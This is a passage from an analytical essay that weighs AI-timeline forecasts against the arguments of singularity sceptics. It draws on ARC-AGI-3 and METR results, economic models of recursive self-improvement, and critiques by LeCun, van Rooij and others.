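Growth will probably slow because budgets can't multiply indefinitely, and the later dates in the right-hand column would then be too early. The 2025 date for the lifetime anchor has passed without a second Industrial Revolution, which is some evidence against an anchor that Cotra already doubted. The other dates can't be checked yet. So far the data show only that Cotra underestimated growth, though Alexander calls her conclusion 20 years too late. Her median could still be right if the training requirement is much higher than she thought.

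Alexander also thinks that the shortest horizons are ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience it takes to judge a change during training, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do. A model might learn from quick feedback and still be able to complete long tasks.

### How much the brain contributed

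The method was right that developers would keep getting better AI by spending much more on computation. When Alexander first described the report in 2022, a billion-dollar training run by 2025 sounded absurd to him. By 2026 he credited Cotra with more or less predicting the data-centre boom. But those successes came from her forecasts of spending and prices rather than the biological anchors.

Alexander also defends the anchors, arguing that the extreme ones cancel out and leave a plausible value in the middle. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging helps only if each estimate has some connection to the truth. In a calculation with five steps, errors of a factor of two at each step typically combine into an error of less than a factor of five. But if one step rests on a false idea, the error can be any size, and averaging in other doubtful estimates won't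 fix it. In his April 2020 review of a draft, David Roodman also aimed his main criticism at the report's "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

Cotra took several numbers from biology, including the brain's speed, the length of childhood and the size of the genome. Only the brain's speed required recent progress in neuroscience, and even a large error in it has a limited effect on the forecast date. If effective computation grows 10.7× a year, a tenfold error in a training requirement moves the date by about one year. At the 3.6× a year that Cotra expected, it moves the date by 1.8 years. Going from one end of Carlsmith's range for the brain to the other, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, therefore moves the date from the lifetime calculation by about four years at the faster rate and seven at the slower one. The effect is larger for the neural network anchors,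 because a faster brain also implies a model with more parameters, which needs more training data.

Later forecasters have kept Cotra's framework but replaced its biology-based estimates. Kokotajlo substituted his own estimate of the computation needed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he leads, based its requirement for an AI that can replace human programmers on the length of the software tasks that current models can complete. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on trends in computing now centre on the 2030s.

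## What machine learning has done to the sceptics' argument

Allen and Greaves expected that our ignorance of how minds work would hold back both AI built from scratch and copies of the brain. According to Innovation Toronto, they called existing AI "narrow, rigid, and brittle."

In 2011 it was fair to call AI programs brittle. Communications of the ACM gives the example of Tartan Racing, a robot car that won a driving contest in 2007 but could do nothing except drive. If AI needed a theory of intelligence, its programs should still be brittle, because neuroscientists have yet to agree on one.

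The word "singularity" joins three claims about AI, and the evidence for them differs a great deal:

- Engineers can build broadly capable AI, which copes with many kinds of unfamiliar problem.
- AI will match people at all mental work.
- AI will speed up its own development without needing ever more people and computers.

### Unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that work like simple video games, is a good test of brittleness because it comes without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation, while every leading AI model scored below 1%.

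The score for each level depends on efficiency:

score = (actions by a good human player ÷ actions by the AI)²

The good player is the second best of ten people trying the game for the first time, and the score can't exceed 100%. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as this person gets 1%, so a low score can mean either that the AI succeeded slowly or that it failed.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | With reasoning kept between moves |
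|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The Standard figures are better for comparing companies, and the Adapter figure is closer to what a customer with the right settings would get.

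Some harnesses make a score meaningless. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that people had written for it, then 0% on a game it hadn't seen. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

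Even 62.7% is a strong result. A model that was equally efficient on every level would get that score if it used about 26% more actions than the second-best of ten people.

Companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. It did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. So Opus 5 was still somewhat brittle in July, although that test came before Astra.

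Progress in mathematics has been just as quick. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026. OpenAI has since claimed several research results. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, one disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Outside experts have not yet reviewed the claim.

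METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. By METR's figures, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated three years later. That is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

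However, some tenfold increases in task length are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early growth less impressive, but not the later growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

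Allen and Greaves's description no longer fits. The same general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of new games, and their designers didn't need a detailed account of the brain to build them.

### All the mental work people do

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly what forecasters on this subject mean by human-level AI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize disagrees with using its benchmark as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out much of the real world's complexity.

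AI does worst at work that a computer can't score. For example, it is hard to use reinforcement learning to train AI to choose research directions, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an updated assessment that included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

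In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes a related case from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that in real research, models can handle only much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short time to establish a new trend. But benchmark designers have to choose tasks they can mark, so it is plausible that their results overstate what AI can do.

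Surveys still put human-level AI decades away:

| Respondents | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, same survey | same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

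The first two rows come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The 2023 survey shows why median forecasts deserve little weight. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the median dates for these two milestones are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues say the later milestone also requires companies to deploy the machines. But respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap.

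The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its median forecasts are still reasonable evidence that human-level AI isn't certain to come soon, but they don't give much reason to think it will take until mid-century.

### Acceleration that sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could keep accelerating AI progress if the number of researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Automating AI research wouldn't guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

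Their model contains a feedback loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if:

R × E × C > 1

- **R** is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so R is about 1.
- **E** is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
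- **C** is the number of index points that come from multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7. It is about 6.5.

The threshold for E is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point. To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when any benefit was doubtful, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% a point, and even that is probably too high because it relies on the engineers' own impressions.

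At 9%, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. A loop this weak still speeds up progress. In a simple version of the model, if outside inputs alone would make algorithms improve at a rate g, a loop of strength s eventually raises the rate to:

g ÷ (1 − s)

With s at 0.56, progress becomes about 2.3 times as fast and then stays at that rate. If s reaches 1, progress keeps accelerating.

A measured speed-up is therefore not enough to show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR reported one on 5 November 2026, after an investigation inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

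A loop of about 0.5 would eventually double the speed, but a stronger loop could also pass through that speed while still accelerating. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. But METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

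AI agents working alone have achieved less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours' work. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small improvements.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to pick the higher ones. A better robot reaches higher, so the question is whether each generation of agent finds enough new improvements to build the next.

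Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is likely to come first in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the results. AI could then become extraordinarily good at improving benchmark scores while remaining mediocre at judgement. But they also think a narrow system might discover a much better way to learn, which would quickly broaden its abilities.

The first claim has strong support, the second remains unproved, and nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how close the third is. Their September estimate put the loop below the threshold but also suggested it was getting stronger.

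### What the brain still does better

Today's best brain-based argument for scepticism is that people learn language from far less data than machines do. A person who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 20, and an avid reader might double that. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

| | Person by age 20 | Largest Llama 3.1 model | Ratio |
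|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 110 million | about 11 trillion | 100,000 |
| Energy used while learning | 3,500 kWh | about 22 million kWh | 6,200 |

The energy figure for the brain is based on the assumption that it uses 20 watts continuously. The figure for the model is the 30.84 million processor-hours that Meta reported, multiplied by each processor's 700-watt rating. Cooling and networking would add to the model's total.

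A common reply is that evolution has already trained the brain. The genome is far too small to contain anything like trillions of words, so if evolution explains the difference, it must have supplied a better way to learn or useful starting assumptions. AI developers would like to have both.

A better reply is that the comparison mixes two kinds of learning. Llama learned far more facts and languages in training than any person knows, and a trained model can then pick up a new task from very little data. In ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The brain's advantage is that it learns from little data without vast preparation, but this matters less if a company only has to prepare a model once and can then copy it.

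People also keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a model's connections usually stay fixed after training. Developers make up for this with notes, longer inputs and summaries of earlier work, which help a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score to keeping its reasoning and condensing its history. But the benchmark's puzzle games are short, and a person can spend years becoming good at a job. The lack of this continued learning is also Byrnes's main reason for thinking language models need replacing, and no benchmark result so far has answered it.

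Energy is a weaker objection. A 700-watt processor uses as much power as 35 brains, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs only 7 cents an hour. A company could power 100 such processors for $7 an hour, less than it pays most professionals. High energy use limits how many AI systems the world can run and may slow the growth of training, but it doesn't stop any one system from being intelligent.

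The brain proves that a learner can be much more efficient than current AI. That is a good reason to study how the brain works, and to expect AI to improve if researchers find out. The brain's efficiency would support a late date for human-level AI only if developers could neither make up for AI's inefficiency with more data and power nor find a better method themselves.

### LeCun's case against language models

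Yann LeCun, who trained some of the first successful convolutional networks, makes the best-known argument that more data and computing power won't be enough to reach human-level intelligence. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

His main reason is that text leaves out most of what people learn about the physical world. In 2024 he compared a language model with a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours:

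16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun put the text used to train a large model at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth of his estimate for the data a child takes in. By this count the child learns from more data than the model, which undercuts the usual claim that children need less. He concludes that AI should learn from video and other sensory input.

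People who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason perfectly well, so a mind doesn't need large amounts of visual data. Most visual data is also repetitive. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a learner can only predict what comes next if the world has regular patterns. His point is strongest for physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies have needed enormous amounts of driving data to train self-driving cars. But when Kurzweil's critics discuss human-level AI, they mostly mean mental work, for which text is much more informative than visual data.

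LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes one token after another. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer irrecoverably astray, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. This calculation assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. A model that tests its software and fixes the bugs can make many errors and still finish the task. The growth in METR's time horizons is good evidence that models often recover.

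LeCun's alternative is a system with a "world model", which predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can plan. It would predict a more abstract description of a video rather than every pixel, ignoring details such as the movement of individual leaves. ARC Prize found that Astra represented games as compact sets of logical rules and used them to plan. Those rules are a kind of world model, though for very simple worlds. A purpose-built design may work better in more complicated worlds, as LeCun argues, but the result weakens his claim that language models can't develop world models.

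### A proof that learning human cognition is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) go further than LeCun. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they offer a mathematical proof that no practical method can produce humanlike cognition by learning from data. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An engineer can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and humanlike responses to them.
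2. She has to find a program, below some size limit, that responds suitably to new situations noticeably more often than chance.
3. Suppose she had a fast method that always succeeded when such a program existed. She could use it to tell data that follow a short hidden rule from data that no short program can predict better than chance. She would run the method and test the resulting program on fresh examples.
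4. Telling these apart is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general solution would also solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. So the engineer's method can't exist.

The second step sets a very low bar, which makes the result sound devastating. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems are at best "decoys" that superficially resemble human minds.

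Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The third step requires a method to work for every possible source of examples, including sources that someone has designed to hide their rule, as a good code does. An engineer only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure, and neural networks find some kinds of structure much more easily than others. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "humanlike" precisely and show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases.

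Successful language models don't refute the theorem by themselves, since it concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis wouldn't refute it either, because a method can be faster than exponential and still much too slow. But Guerzhoy's objection is enough to show that the theorem is no basis for a forecast. People routinely solve useful examples of NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, because the examples they meet are rarely the hardest ones.

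### Which objections depended on neuroscience

Linden points to the gap between data and understanding, Horgan to the undeciphered neural code, and Bray to the computing done by molecules. These are reasons to expect slow progress in brain science, and they remain good objections to early dates for copying a brain. They affect the date of human-level AI only if its builders need the missing knowledge, and a decade of machine learning has made that need much less likely.

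Allen made the same assumption when he told Forbes that engineering a brain was like asking a medieval blacksmith to reverse engineer a jet engine, a comparison Innovation Toronto repeats. The blacksmith would certainly fail, but his failure wouldn't show whether someone could build a different engine. Nicolelis's claim that brains are not computable has a similar weakness, since programs keep doing more of the work that was supposed to require a brain.

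Allen and Greaves's doubts about AI built from scratch are harder to classify because they rested on both a theory and an observation. They argued that the complexity brake would slow AI research too, and they observed that AI programs were brittle. The observation is out of date, but a weaker form of the theory could still be true if judgement or lifelong learning turns out to be much harder than the problems AI has already solved.

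Other sceptics didn't rely on neuroscience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a 2008 post also called *The Singularity Is Far*, guessed that human-level AI would take centuries or millennia, though he allowed for a surprise. He argued that researchers first had to answer much easier questions, which they couldn't yet do. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. Progress in the last few years supports Yudkowsky's point. Aaronson later worked for a time at OpenAI.

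The roboticist Rodney Brooks's objection to extending exponential curves indefinitely is still sensible. But he supported it by saying that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, which is no longer true. Naam's earlier essay, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, relied partly on the lack of incentives to build strong AI, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

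Toby Walsh's objection has held up better. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh accepts that machines may become very capable but doubts that this would lead to runaway self-improvement, partly because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Brain research can't settle this question, but AI companies could by publishing the productivity gain from each new generation of models.
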